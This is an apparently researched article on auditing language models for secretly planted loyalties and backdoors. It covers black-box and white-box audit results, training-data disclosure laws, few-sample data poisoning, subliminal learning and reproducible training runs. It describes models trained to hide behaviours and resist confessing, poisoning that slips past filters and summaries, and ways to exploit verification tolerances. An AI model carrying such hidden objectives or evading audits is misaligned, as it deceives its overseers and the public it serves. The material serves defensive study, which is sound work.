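| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Little different from untrained models |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Little different from untrained models |
| The activation condition | 0% | Little different from untrained models |
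| The principal | 0% to 17% | Little different from untrained models |
| The principal and the condition | Not counted as detection | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits |

Even auditors who knew the activation condition found nothing with the fixed tests. Most of those tests rely on the model to describe its loyalty, and a model can have a tendency without being able to describe it. The best result, 17%, came from questioning the 7-billion-weight model directly about the right politician.

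Lamerton and Roger counted a confession only if it matched the actual principal, condition and behaviour, because models under pressure often invent secret objectives to satisfy the questioner. An AI judge flagged 106 apparent successes across all the models and levels, but only 71 were confirmed by hand. A real auditor would not already know the model's loyalty, and so would struggle to tell an invented confession from a true one.

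Each percentage for the fixed tests is based on only 30 answers, from ten prompts used three times each. The 17% is five answers out of 30, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%. A single result of zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The zeros are more convincing together, because every combination of model and test at the three lowest levels produced one.

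Petri ran only 20 audits for each model at each level, and even the fully informed ones were hard to interpret. The smallest trained model behaved loyally in 40% of them, but an untrained model of the same size gave loyal-looking answers in 70%, because it was poor at refusing extreme requests from anybody. To separate loyalty from weak refusal, Lamerton and Roger repeated the audit on the 7-billion-weight model with four other politicians in the principal's place. The real principal stood out on three of Petri's four measures, but he did not stand out when they repeated the comparison with auditors who didn't know the condition.

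Another reason for caution about the low detection rates is that some audits may have failed because the loyalty was weak rather than well hidden. It showed in about 70% of Lamerton and Roger's test conversations, but activated less reliably in Petri's conversations, which were less like those in training. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker could make it more reliable. That would give an informed auditor more to find, but would hardly help one who never creates a situation that activates the loyalty.

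Lamerton and Roger suggest that auditors could test every plausible pairing of principal and condition and compare how often the model misbehaves in each. With 200 possible principals and 50 possible conditions, there are 10,000 pairings. At 20 audits per pairing, that requires 200,000 long conversations, not counting controls. They consider an exhaustive search impractical, so auditors would have to start with the most likely suspects. This is easier for a state that fears one particular rival than for a member of the public who has no idea whom the model might serve.

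### AuditBench and the tools that auditors use

We can't learn much about auditing in general from a single planted loyalty. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Others included flattery, invented citations and scepticism towards AI regulation. The researchers also trained the models not to confess.

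An AI agent then investigated each model, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and whichever extra tool the researchers were testing. It finished by listing ten guesses, and the investigation succeeded if any of them was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Without the second model's help, the agent did no better with plain-text continuation than with chat, largely because it seldom used the tool. It never tried the tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

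The test behind these figures was easier than a real audit. The agent knew that there was something to find, and it could succeed even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. In a real audit, the model might contain nothing hidden, and a list of ten suspicions would need further evidence to support any of them.

The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a professional attacker's model would resemble, but the attacker could run the same tools beforehand and keep training the model until the tools failed.

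One result offers a way around the sampling problem. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this in ordinary conversation, because it had no reason to claim to work there. But when a tool made the models write the user's side of the conversation, the users they wrote said they were from Anthropic, which was the condition that triggered the behaviour. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

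Lamerton and Roger's similar test found nothing until the auditor knew the principal, so attackers may be able to avoid this leak. But Lamerton and Roger used only ten hand-written prompts, and in the one they print, they begin by telling the model that it has a secret loyalty. Sheshadri and colleagues had a model write a varied set of prompts. Running Sheshadri and colleagues' tool on Lamerton and Roger's models would show whether the variety explains the different results.

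The agent often failed even after finding a clue. One group of models grew steadily more excitable during a conversation, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. In other runs, a tool intended to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the gap between what a tool can reveal and what an agent concludes from it may narrow as agents become more capable, so the results for a small model like Haiku 4.5 may not be the best achievable.

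### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. White-box methods read or alter these numbers, so they require access to the weights. They are appealing because a model with a conditional loyalty has to compute whether the condition is present, and that computation might be detectable in the activations even when the answer looks normal.

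Some evidence suggests that white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, can detect what black-box tests miss. Lamerton and Roger cite MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that simple classifiers trained on a model's activations could detect when a model with a planted backdoor was about to misbehave. They also cite a 2025 auditing game in which white-box tools recovered a hidden objective that direct questions never did. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box methods themselves, but they encourage others to do so using their models.

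AuditBench is less encouraging. On one of the easier groups of models, five white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than through ordinary conversation. In one successful case, a tool that breaks activations into recognisable concepts found several related to AI regulation. The agent then asked the model about AI policy and found its bias in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. But with a black-box tool, the agent found the same model's bias in 15 of 16 runs.

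White-box tools also depend partly on which inputs are sampled, because activations exist only while the model is processing an input. Most of the white-box tools in AuditBench use activations from 50 general questions. If none of those questions comes close to the condition that triggers the loyalty, the activations may show little sign of it. According to cryptographic theory, for some kinds of model an attacker can also plant a backdoor that no feasible test would detect.

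One of the more promising techniques compares a model's activations before and after a stage of training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent used the differences to infer what the extra training was about, much more accurately than it could by questioning the model. The narrow training used in these experiments leaves unusually clear traces, so a loyalty spread through a model's whole training might be harder to detect. The auditor also needs a trustworthy earlier checkpoint, which only the developer can supply. Lamerton and Roger also had more success screening the training data than questioning the finished models.

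## What disclosing training data can reveal

Training data can reveal what activates a hidden loyalty, which a tester questioning the finished model has to guess. The conversations planted to instill the loyalty usually contain both the activation condition and the principal's name. How much a reader can find depends on how much of the data the developer discloses, and to whom.

### Four degrees of disclosure

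Suppose an engineer adds 5,000 conversations to a model's post-training data. In each one, an official asks an assistant to compare three invented bids for a public contract, one of which is always from the same conglomerate. The assistant prefers the conglomerate's bid a little more often than it should. One of the AI company's internal models wrote the conversations, so they read like the rest of the data.

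If the company publishes only a summary of the data in broad categories, readers will learn that the model trained partly on synthetic conversations, but not that any of them involve bids. A full list of sources would name each dataset and give its size and origin. Readers could then see an entry for 5,000 procurement conversations and ask who made them and why, but they couldn't see which bidder wins in them.

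An auditor with full access could open the file, count the winners and check who added the file. If the conglomerate wins 36% of the 5,000 comparisons, it wins 1,800, compared with about 1,667 under fair treatment. That gap is four standard deviations. The company can't explain it by the conglomerate's record of finishing bridges on time, because the bids are invented. But the auditor has to think to count the winners, or run software that counts them for every company named in the data.

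If a developer publishes all of its training data, anyone can count how often a name appears in it. A rival bidder might spot the conglomerate's name much sooner than an auditor would, and researchers could return to the data years later with better tools. Researchers could also run experiments. The developers of Pythia, a family of open models, published its code and intermediate checkpoints. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used these in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* to resume training from the halfway point and test the effect of adding poisoned documents.

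Commercial developers have strong reasons not to publish all their training data. It contains copyrighted and personal material, and their choice of data is a trade secret. Publication can also help attackers. Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to keep their data filters confidential, since an attacker who knows how a filter works can write poisoned data that passes it. Sharing the data only with an auditor bound to confidentiality avoids most of these problems, but then the public has to trust the auditor.

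### The European Union's public summary

The EU requires a summary with part of a list of sources. Under the AI Act, every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe must publish one, even if it releases the model under an open-source licence. Model specifications under the Code of Practice go to the AI Office, but these summaries go on the company's website. The form to fill in is part of the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Among other things, a company has to disclose:

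- whether the model trained on less than 1 billion tokens of text, between 1 billion and 10 trillion, or more
- the name of any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images
- whether the company licensed data commercially from rights holders
- the names of its web crawlers, when they collected data, and the top 10% of web domains by amount of content scraped (smaller companies can list fewer)
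- whether it trained on data from its users, and which products the data came from
- which AI models generated synthetic data for training

The summary must cover post-training as well as pre-training. Examples written by hired experts and human ratings used in reinforcement learning belong under "other sources", where the company describes them in its own words. For synthetic data, the company must name any general-purpose models on the market that it used. It must also provide some information about any other models it used, including its own unreleased ones. This can include a general description of their training data, partly so that a company can't avoid disclosing a source by passing it through another model first.

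The Commission wrote the form mainly for people with legal rights in the data, such as authors and people whose personal information a company has collected. They need to know roughly where the data came from. Someone looking for a loyalty needs to know what the model learned from individual examples, but the Commission doesn't require companies to disclose the examples or even the exact mix of sources.

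The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the form correctly and demand corrections. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission says the Office won't check whether a company used specific content in training. Routine supervision would therefore be unlikely to catch a company that left the engineer's conversations out of its summary.

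OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) shows how much one developer disclosed. It is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office could begin enforcement and more than seven months after the model's release. The text data contains more than 10 trillion tokens, and the only public dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. OpenAI lists types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources, instead of the domain names requested on the form. It names GPT-5, its o-series models and the GPT-4 family as sources of synthetic data. It also mentions unnamed "specialized internal and third-party models" that may have produced examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety.

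If somebody had secretly added the 5,000 procurement conversations to GPT-5.2's training data, OpenAI could have published the same seven-page summary. The conversations would count as synthetic examples from an internal model, which the summary already covers.

### Compliance in 2026

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could find only four published summaries of training content, and a Microsoft document that resembled one (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored each document on up to 242 points, such as whether the company had named its crawlers. The summary for Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss public initiative, did best, scoring 93% for transparency. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33%. When the document asked whether public data had been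 used, Microsoft answered that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

A summary can score high without telling readers much about the data. Bria AI's summary scored 87% for transparency and 95% for usefulness, but its model was trained only on licensed data, and the form asks very little about such data. The evaluators were also grading documents, so a well-written summary of the wrong data could have scored just as high.

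Many more companies had published summaries by August. As enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, searched for them and reported the results in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It found 39 and thought that another 20 models should have had one. The typical grade was C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No company had listed the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl without giving the version, so readers couldn't look up which pages the model might have trained on. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among Chinese developers, the Lab found a summary only from MiniMax.

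The Lab is sharing its findings with the AI Office, which could order companies to improve their disclosures. A list of crawled domains would help someone who already suspects a particular website, but it wouldn't help anyone find examples that an insider had written.

### California's AB 2013

California has its own disclosure law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024). Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems to post documentation on their websites about the systems' training data, as set out in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*. The requirement covers systems released in 2022 or later that are publicly available to Californians, whether free or paid. Developers must also post documentation before releasing a new system or a substantial modification of an old one. The documentation must include "a high-level summary of the datasets"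 used in development.

The law covers post-training because its definition of training includes testing, validating and fine-tuning, according to the National Law Review. It therefore covers synthetic conversations that a developer uses to fine-tune a model. But a high-level summary of a dataset needn't include any of its contents, so a developer could comply without disclosing a single conversation.

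The exemptions in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* include systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes and available only to a federal body. A secret loyalty would be most dangerous for these federal buyers, though they may be able to get a developer to disclose more to them privately than California requires it to publish.

The first filings were brief. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's were broad and general, followed the law's "high-level summary" wording, and left out details of particular datasets that the companies regard as commercially sensitive. Both companies could reasonably say that this is what the law requires. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), Caroline Meinhardt, Daniel Ho and other Stanford researchers compare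 such rules to nutrition labels and argue that the rules' designers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

### How little poison it takes

Better rules could produce much more detailed summaries, but even a very good one would miss a small amount of poisoned data. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

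Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

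The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to about 420,000 tokens. The last row of this table assumes that 250 would still be enough for a much larger model, but Souly and colleagues didn't test one that large.

| Training data | Share that was poisoned |
|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (model with 600 million weights) | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (model with 13 billion weights) | 0.00016% |
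| 10 trillion tokens (the least GPT-5.2 could have used) | 0.000004% |

No summary organised by source could show this poisoning. In a collection of public datasets totalling 10 trillion tokens, the EU's 3% threshold means that a company must name a dataset only if it exceeds 300 billion tokens, about 700,000 times the size of the poisoned data. If an attacker spread the poisoned documents over 250 small blogs, those blogs would also rank well below the top 10% of domains.

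A complete list of training data domains would help only if a domain itself looked suspicious. Banerjee and Aarne recount that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public GitHub repositories, and DeepSeek R1 learned from it to drop its safety guardrails for users who knew how to ask. GitHub's presence on a complete list of DeepSeek's sources would not have raised suspicion, since most developers train on code from there.

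Serving a politician is a much more complex behavior than producing gibberish. When Lamerton and Roger mixed their loyalty data with ordinary conversations, the model saw poisoned examples about 48,000 times during training. At 1,000 tokens each, that would be 48 million tokens, or about 0.0005% of a 10-trillion-token dataset. That is more than 100 times the figure for the gibberish backdoor, but still far too small to show up in a summary of the training data.

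Post-training data is a better place to look for poisoning, because the dataset is smaller and poisoned examples make up a larger share of it. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, so that it would answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. Attackers also have some reason to prefer post-training, since further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors the team had planted during pre-training.

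### Using a model to read the data

A training set of 10 trillion tokens is too large for people to read, but an AI model could read all of it. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, one pass would cost $10 million. A post-training set of a million conversations, at 1,000 tokens each, would cost $1,000. Reading a small random sample is cheaper still, but it works only when poisoned documents are common. In Souly and colleagues' largest models, roughly one training document in a million was poisoned, so a small random sample would probably miss the poison, just as random tests would probably miss a rare loyalty.

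Lamerton and Roger tested sampling on datasets with a much larger share of poisoned transcripts. They mixed their loyalty data with ordinary conversations in three proportions, drew 100 transcripts from each mix, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each transcript was, from 1 to 5. They then checked how many of the transcripts rated 5 were poisoned.

| Share of training data that was poisoned | Transcripts rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
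|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These results are better than those from questioning the finished models. When Lamerton and Roger ran their fixed black-box tests on the models trained on these mixes, they got a confession at most 3% of the time, even after telling the auditor who the principal was. The monitor needed only 100 transcripts to find at least one poisoned example in each mix. An investigator who has one poisoned example can search for others like it, find the file they came from and ask who put it there.

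But the sample is so small that one out of three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 79%. A random hundred transcripts from the 12.5% mix would contain about 12 poisoned ones, and the monitor gave only five the top rating, so it probably missed more than half of them. Lamerton and Roger's examples were also unusually easy to spot, because in many of them the assistant encourages violence or sabotage. In the procurement file, every conversation would look like a sensible comparison of bids, and a monitor that rated them one at a time might give them all a 1.

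False alarms become a serious problem when poisoned documents are rare. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless document in 1,000 would raise about 10 million false alarms in a pre-training set of 10 billion documents. If 250 of those documents were poisoned, they would be lost among the false alarms. In a post-training set of a million conversations, the same monitor would raise only about 1,000 false alarms. If that set contained 5,000 planted conversations and the monitor caught half of them, most of its flags would be correct.

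Developers could delete everything the monitor flags without checking it, but they would lose useful data, and an attacker could still get through by planting more. If a filter catches a share $r$ of poisoned documents and the attacker needs 250 to survive, they must plant

$$\frac{250}{1-r}$$

If a filter catches 99.9% of the planted documents, the attacker needs to plant 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne work through a similar example for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, and find that the attacker would need to plant less than 0.0003% of the data. That is a lot of text for one person to get onto the web unnoticed, but probably not for a state. A good filter still makes the attack much harder, and defenders can test it by adding known bad examples and checking whether it catches them.

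Banerjee and Aarne think it may be easier to search for the training examples behind a particular suspected behaviour, such as favouring a rival state, than to search for anything suspicious. The search could also start from behaviour that a tester notices in the model. If an assistant is unusually favourable to one conglomerate, an auditor with the training data can look for every example that mentions that conglomerate.

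In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues had one group of researchers train models with hidden objectives and other groups try to discover those objectives with different kinds of access. White-box tools succeeded where direct questions failed, which is some evidence of how much access matters. These tools work on a model's activations, so they need the weights. Banerjee and Aarne recommend giving auditors the training data as well, so that they can check a suspicion from the weights against the data, or the reverse.

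### Subliminal learning

All of these methods depend on a planted example looking different from an innocent one, at least to someone who knows what to look for. This condition fails in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in July 2025. A teacher model with some trait generates data unrelated to that trait, and a student model trained on the data acquires the trait anyway. The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and the student come from the same base model.

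Suppose an engineer trains a copy of a company's base model to favour a conglomerate. The copy then writes 100,000 arithmetic exercises with worked solutions. The engineer deletes any that mention companies, bids or contracts, and adds the rest to the training data of the company's next assistant, which starts from the same base model. An auditor who read every exercise would find correct arithmetic, but the assistant might still end up favouring the conglomerate.

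A simplified calculation shows why this is possible and why the shared base matters. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the base model. The student starts there, and the teacher has slightly different weights, $\theta_0+\delta$, where $\delta$ includes whatever makes it loyal. The student learns by adjusting its output numbers towards the teacher's on some input $x$, so as to reduce half the squared difference between them. If $J(x)$ describes how the outputs change when each weight changes a little, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J(x)\delta$. One update with step size $\eta$ then changes the student's weights by

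$$\Delta = \eta\,J(x)^{\top}J(x)\,\delta$$

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, we can multiply the two changes together:

$$\delta^{\top}\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J(x)\delta\rVert^{2} \geq 0$$

The result is a square, so it can't be negative, whatever $x$ is about. Learning to copy the teacher's arithmetic can therefore pull all of the student's weights towards the teacher's, including the differences that make the teacher loyal. If the student had started from a different base model, $\delta$ would no longer be the difference between the two models, and the argument would fail.

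Real training differs from this calculation because the student usually learns from the text the teacher wrote, not from its exact output numbers, and takes many large steps. The calculation also doesn't guarantee that the loyalty carries over, since the student could become more like the teacher mostly in other respects. But it does explain why removing every mention of the conglomerate may not be enough.

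Banerjee and Aarne report that in later work on disguised data poisoning, data-level defences were insufficient even when the defender knew exactly what the attack was targeting. Lamerton and Roger accept that such methods might defeat their own monitor. These methods take more skill than writing biased conversations and usually require access to the right base model, which an insider is far more likely to have than an outsider.

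### Recording which model wrote each example

An example's origin may be informative even when its content reveals nothing. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record which model generated each synthetic sample, which they consider critical for preventing subliminal learning attacks. An auditor can then be more suspicious of samples written by models that share a base model with the one being trained. The arithmetic exercises would be among these, and the auditor could test the copy that wrote them for signs of a loyalty.

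The record would also help if a company discovered that one of its internal models had been favouring the conglomerate. The company could use it to find every sample that model wrote and every later model trained on those samples, even if nothing in them looked wrong. This matters most if models write training data for their successors, as they might in Forethought's coup scenario.

The EU's summaries are too coarse to show which model wrote which training examples. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 gives a single list of models for all the synthetic data. OpenAI states that GPT-5.2 is not a modification of an earlier model, which is mildly reassuring about the samples that came from GPT-5. But some of the unnamed internal models could share GPT-5.2's base, and readers can't find out from the summary whether any do.

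Because "GPT-5" could refer to many checkpoints, a useful entry would identify the exact version of the model by a hash of its weights and name the base model it came from. It would also have to track the sample through later stages, since companies filter, reword and combine their data. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend logging every change. Data bought from suppliers is harder to trace, because a supplier may not know, or may not admit, that its staff used an AI model to write the examples.

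Whoever writes the entries could falsify them. An engineer who can add files to the training data may also be able to label the loyal copy's exercises as the work of a trusted model. If software logs a hash of each sample when a model generates it, and the engineer can't edit the log, the false label will have no matching entry. An executive who controls the logging system could get around this check, and could also show an auditor a clean dataset that the company never used. Some researchers therefore want proof that the disclosed data produced the weights.

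## Making a training run repeatable

Training the model again is the most direct way to prove that the disclosed data produced the weights. The developer gives a verifier the training record, which includes the data in order, the code, the settings and the random seeds (the starting values for the program's random choices). The verifier repeats the training from this record and hashes the resulting weights. If the hash matches that of the released model, the record produced the model. If an engineer trained the released model on 5,000 conversations that the record leaves out, or swapped the weights file at the end, the hashes will differ.

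This check doesn't show whether the recorded data is clean. If the record includes the 5,000 conversations, the second run will reproduce the loyalty.

### Reproducible builds

The idea of a repeatable training run comes from software. Most people install programs as machine code that somebody else compiled from readable source code. Whoever controls the compiling machine could add a backdoor that nobody would find by reading the source. *Reproducible Builds* (2021) defines a build as reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source with the same dependencies gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Independent parties can then compile the program and publish the hash of the result, and users can reject a vendor's copy that doesn't match.

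Members of the community behind Debian, a free operating system, launched the Reproducible Builds Project in 2015, according to *Lila* (2026). Programs such as the browser Chromium now build reproducibly, but *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that very few independent verifiers exist, and users gain nothing until somebody recompiles a program and compares the result with the published file. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) warns that verifiers who all use the same compromised compiler can all produce the same malicious file.

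In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) proposes applying the same standard to AI models. Existing standards for open AI require less. The Open Source AI Definition asks developers for enough information about their data that a skilled person could build a "substantially equivalent" system. The top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework requires raw training data, intermediate checkpoints and log files. Hatta notes that even with all of these, someone who rebuilds the model may not get identical weights.

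### Why the same recipe gives different weights

The main obstacle is rounding. Computers usually store weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits. Near $10^8$, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing. The order of a sum can therefore change its result:

$$(10^8 + 1) - 10^8 = 0 \qquad\qquad (10^8 - 10^8) + 1 = 1$$

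In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a program adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals.

GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training, split each long sum among many small processors. In some operations, each processor adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can change between two runs on the same machine. Using four GPUs instead of two also changes where the sums are split. Some software times several versions of an operation and uses the fastest, which may differ from run to run.

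These differences start in the last digits, but each update builds on the one before. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the weights of two runs after $t$ updates on the same batches. The update rule gives approximately

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t + r_t$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\eta$ is the step size, $H_t$ describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, and $r_t$ is the new rounding difference. Training shrinks the gap in some directions and widens it in others. A gap that grew by only 0.01% per update would be about 22,000 times larger after 100,000 updates.

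The finished models can differ in important ways. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026) cites a finding by Pham and colleagues that such effects alone changed overall accuracy across identical training runs by up to 2.9%, and accuracy on a single category by up to 52.4%. This complicates the search for a loyalty, because a loyalty may also affect one narrow subject without changing average scores.

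The lower-precision number formats that developers are adopting make the problem worse. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied MXFP4, which stores most numbers in about four bits. Splitting a model across four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many of its predicted tokens in MXFP4 as in a common 16-bit format.

### Different chips, restarts and reinforcement learning

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, had to remove several differences between machines besides rounding order to make a training run repeatable. Some chips round once when computing $a \times b + c$, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Given the same seed, an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU generate three different sequences of random numbers.

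Hardware failures can also change the data the model trains on. In ordinary training software, the order of the batches depends on how many GPUs are reading them. If some GPUs fail and the developer continues with fewer, the same seed can produce different batches from then on.

Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model generates its own training examples. If a rounding difference changes one token, the rest of the answer may change too, along with its score and the next update. Developers also tend to use one program to generate answers and another to compute the updates, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token. The number of answers generated at once matters too, because it changes how the chips split their sums. Thinking Machines found that variation in this number is the main reason a model that always picks its most probable token can give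 different answers to the same question.

A developer could save all the generated answers and let the verifier train on the copies. But then an engineer could slip in a conversation that the model never wrote. To rule that out, the verifier would have to generate each answer again from the right checkpoint, which requires inference (running the model to produce answers) to be repeatable. Some material can't be generated again, such as human ratings or the results of the model's web searches during training. The record has to store these, and the verifier needs some other reason to trust them.

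### Fixing the order of everything

The simplest remedies make the order of the data and the random numbers repeatable. Donaghy and colleagues turned their whole training set into a single sequence that depends only on the seed and the files, however many machines read it. They also calculated each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the run, so any machine gets the same number at the same point.

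Deterministic kernels fix the order of the arithmetic. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, and a deterministic one gives the same result every time on the same machine. This can slow training. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic mode can cut throughput by up to 37.9% in one step, the gradient calculation for attention (the part of a model that relates tokens to one another). Its proposed schedule makes the deterministic version of that step up to 1.28 times faster. The Chinese developer DeepSeek appears to have kept the overall slowdown small. Its report on *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic kernels throughout training and inference, "with minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek wanted them for debugging and for keeping training and inference consistent. Outsiders would still need its training data to repeat the run.

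Inference is also becoming more repeatable. According to *Detent* (2026), vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving models, have modes in which other users' requests don't affect an answer. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way to make the program that generates text in reinforcement learning agree bit for bit with the one that updates the model, even if they use different numbers of GPUs. These advances make repeating post-training much more realistic.

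A verifier whose chips come from another manufacturer needs more than a fixed order of addition, because manufacturers round intermediate results differently. Rhyner and colleagues avoid rounding in the sums. MXFP4 values are so coarse that their products are usually whole-number multiples of a common unit. If the absolute values of the products in a sum add up to less than $2^{24}$ of those units, a 32-bit number can hold every partial sum exactly, so the order doesn't matter. This was true of 99.2% of the matrix-multiplication results they examined. Their software quickly checks whether it can confirm that a result is exact, and uses slower exact arithmetic if it can't. It gave identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA chips after 200 updates of an 8-billion-weight model, though a full training run is much longer.

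### Recording how the trainer rounded

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that allows different GPUs to produce slightly different results and records how to correct them. The trainer computes in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds to 32 bits after each layer of the model. This removes most of the differences, since they begin in the digits that rounding discards. Differences can remain when a value is near a rounding boundary. If the trainer's GPU calculated 2.4999 and the auditor's 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers would give 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

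With this method, the team got identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, both when training an image classifier with 23 million weights and when fine-tuning a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per update, but the trainer couldn't predict which ones it would need, so it had to log millions of rounding decisions.

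Storing those logs would be a serious problem for a large model. The language model's logs took 18 megabytes per update of 512 tokens, even after compression. At that rate, training on 400 billion tokens would need about 14 petabytes of logs, and a bigger model would need more per token.

If the trainer's and auditor's final hashes differ, they can search for the first update on which they disagree. Both save hashes of their weights during training, then compare the ones at the midpoint. If those match, the disagreement began in the second half; otherwise, it began in the first. They then divide that half in the same way, and with 100,000 saved hashes they find the update in about 17 comparisons. A judge can repeat that update alone to check who is right, so neither a dishonest trainer nor a dishonest auditor can win by lying about the result.

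A dishonest trainer could also choose how to round values near a boundary to get a model it prefers. With $n$ such values, it has $2^n$ possible models to choose from. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant an arbitrary backdoor, because all of those models come from the declared data and settings. They are probably right about crude attacks, but they leave open what a patient trainer could do with 20 choices per update, or two million over 100,000 updates.

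| Work | What stays identical | Reported cost | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU | 20% to 40% more training time | 117 million weights |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Repeated computations in DeepSeek's own system | "Minimal" | A flagship model |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Weights on ordinary processors and on NVIDIA and Apple GPUs | About 5 times slower | 1.6 billion weights, full pre-training run |
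| Rhyner and colleagues | Weights on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | 12% to 61% more time per update on larger inputs | 8 billion weights, 200 updates |

### What a tolerance lets through

A verifier who can't get an exact match could accept weights that are close enough. The tolerance has to be larger than the ordinary difference between honest runs, or honest developers would fail the check. An attacker can then make any change within that tolerance.

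A small change can matter a great deal if somebody chooses it carefully. Suppose that a model has $N$ weights and that two honest runs differ by $\varepsilon$ in each one, upwards or downwards at random. Take some behaviour, such as the score that the model gives to a conglomerate's bid, and suppose that moving any weight by $\varepsilon$ changes the score by $g\varepsilon$. The random changes mostly cancel, leaving a typical effect of $g\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$. An attacker who moves every weight by the same $\varepsilon$, but always in the direction that helps the conglomerate, gets

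$$g\varepsilon N = \sqrt{N} \times g\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

For a model with 10 billion weights, the deliberate change has 100,000 times the effect of the accidental one, even though no weight has moved further. A verifier who measured only the distance between the two sets of weights couldn't tell the deliberate change from the accidental one.

In real models, some weights have more influence than others, honest runs don't drift purely at random, and the attacker would have to avoid disturbing other behaviour. But the calculation still shows why distance is a poor measure of safety. Donaghy and colleagues make a similar objection to approximate checks of training, because a few poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

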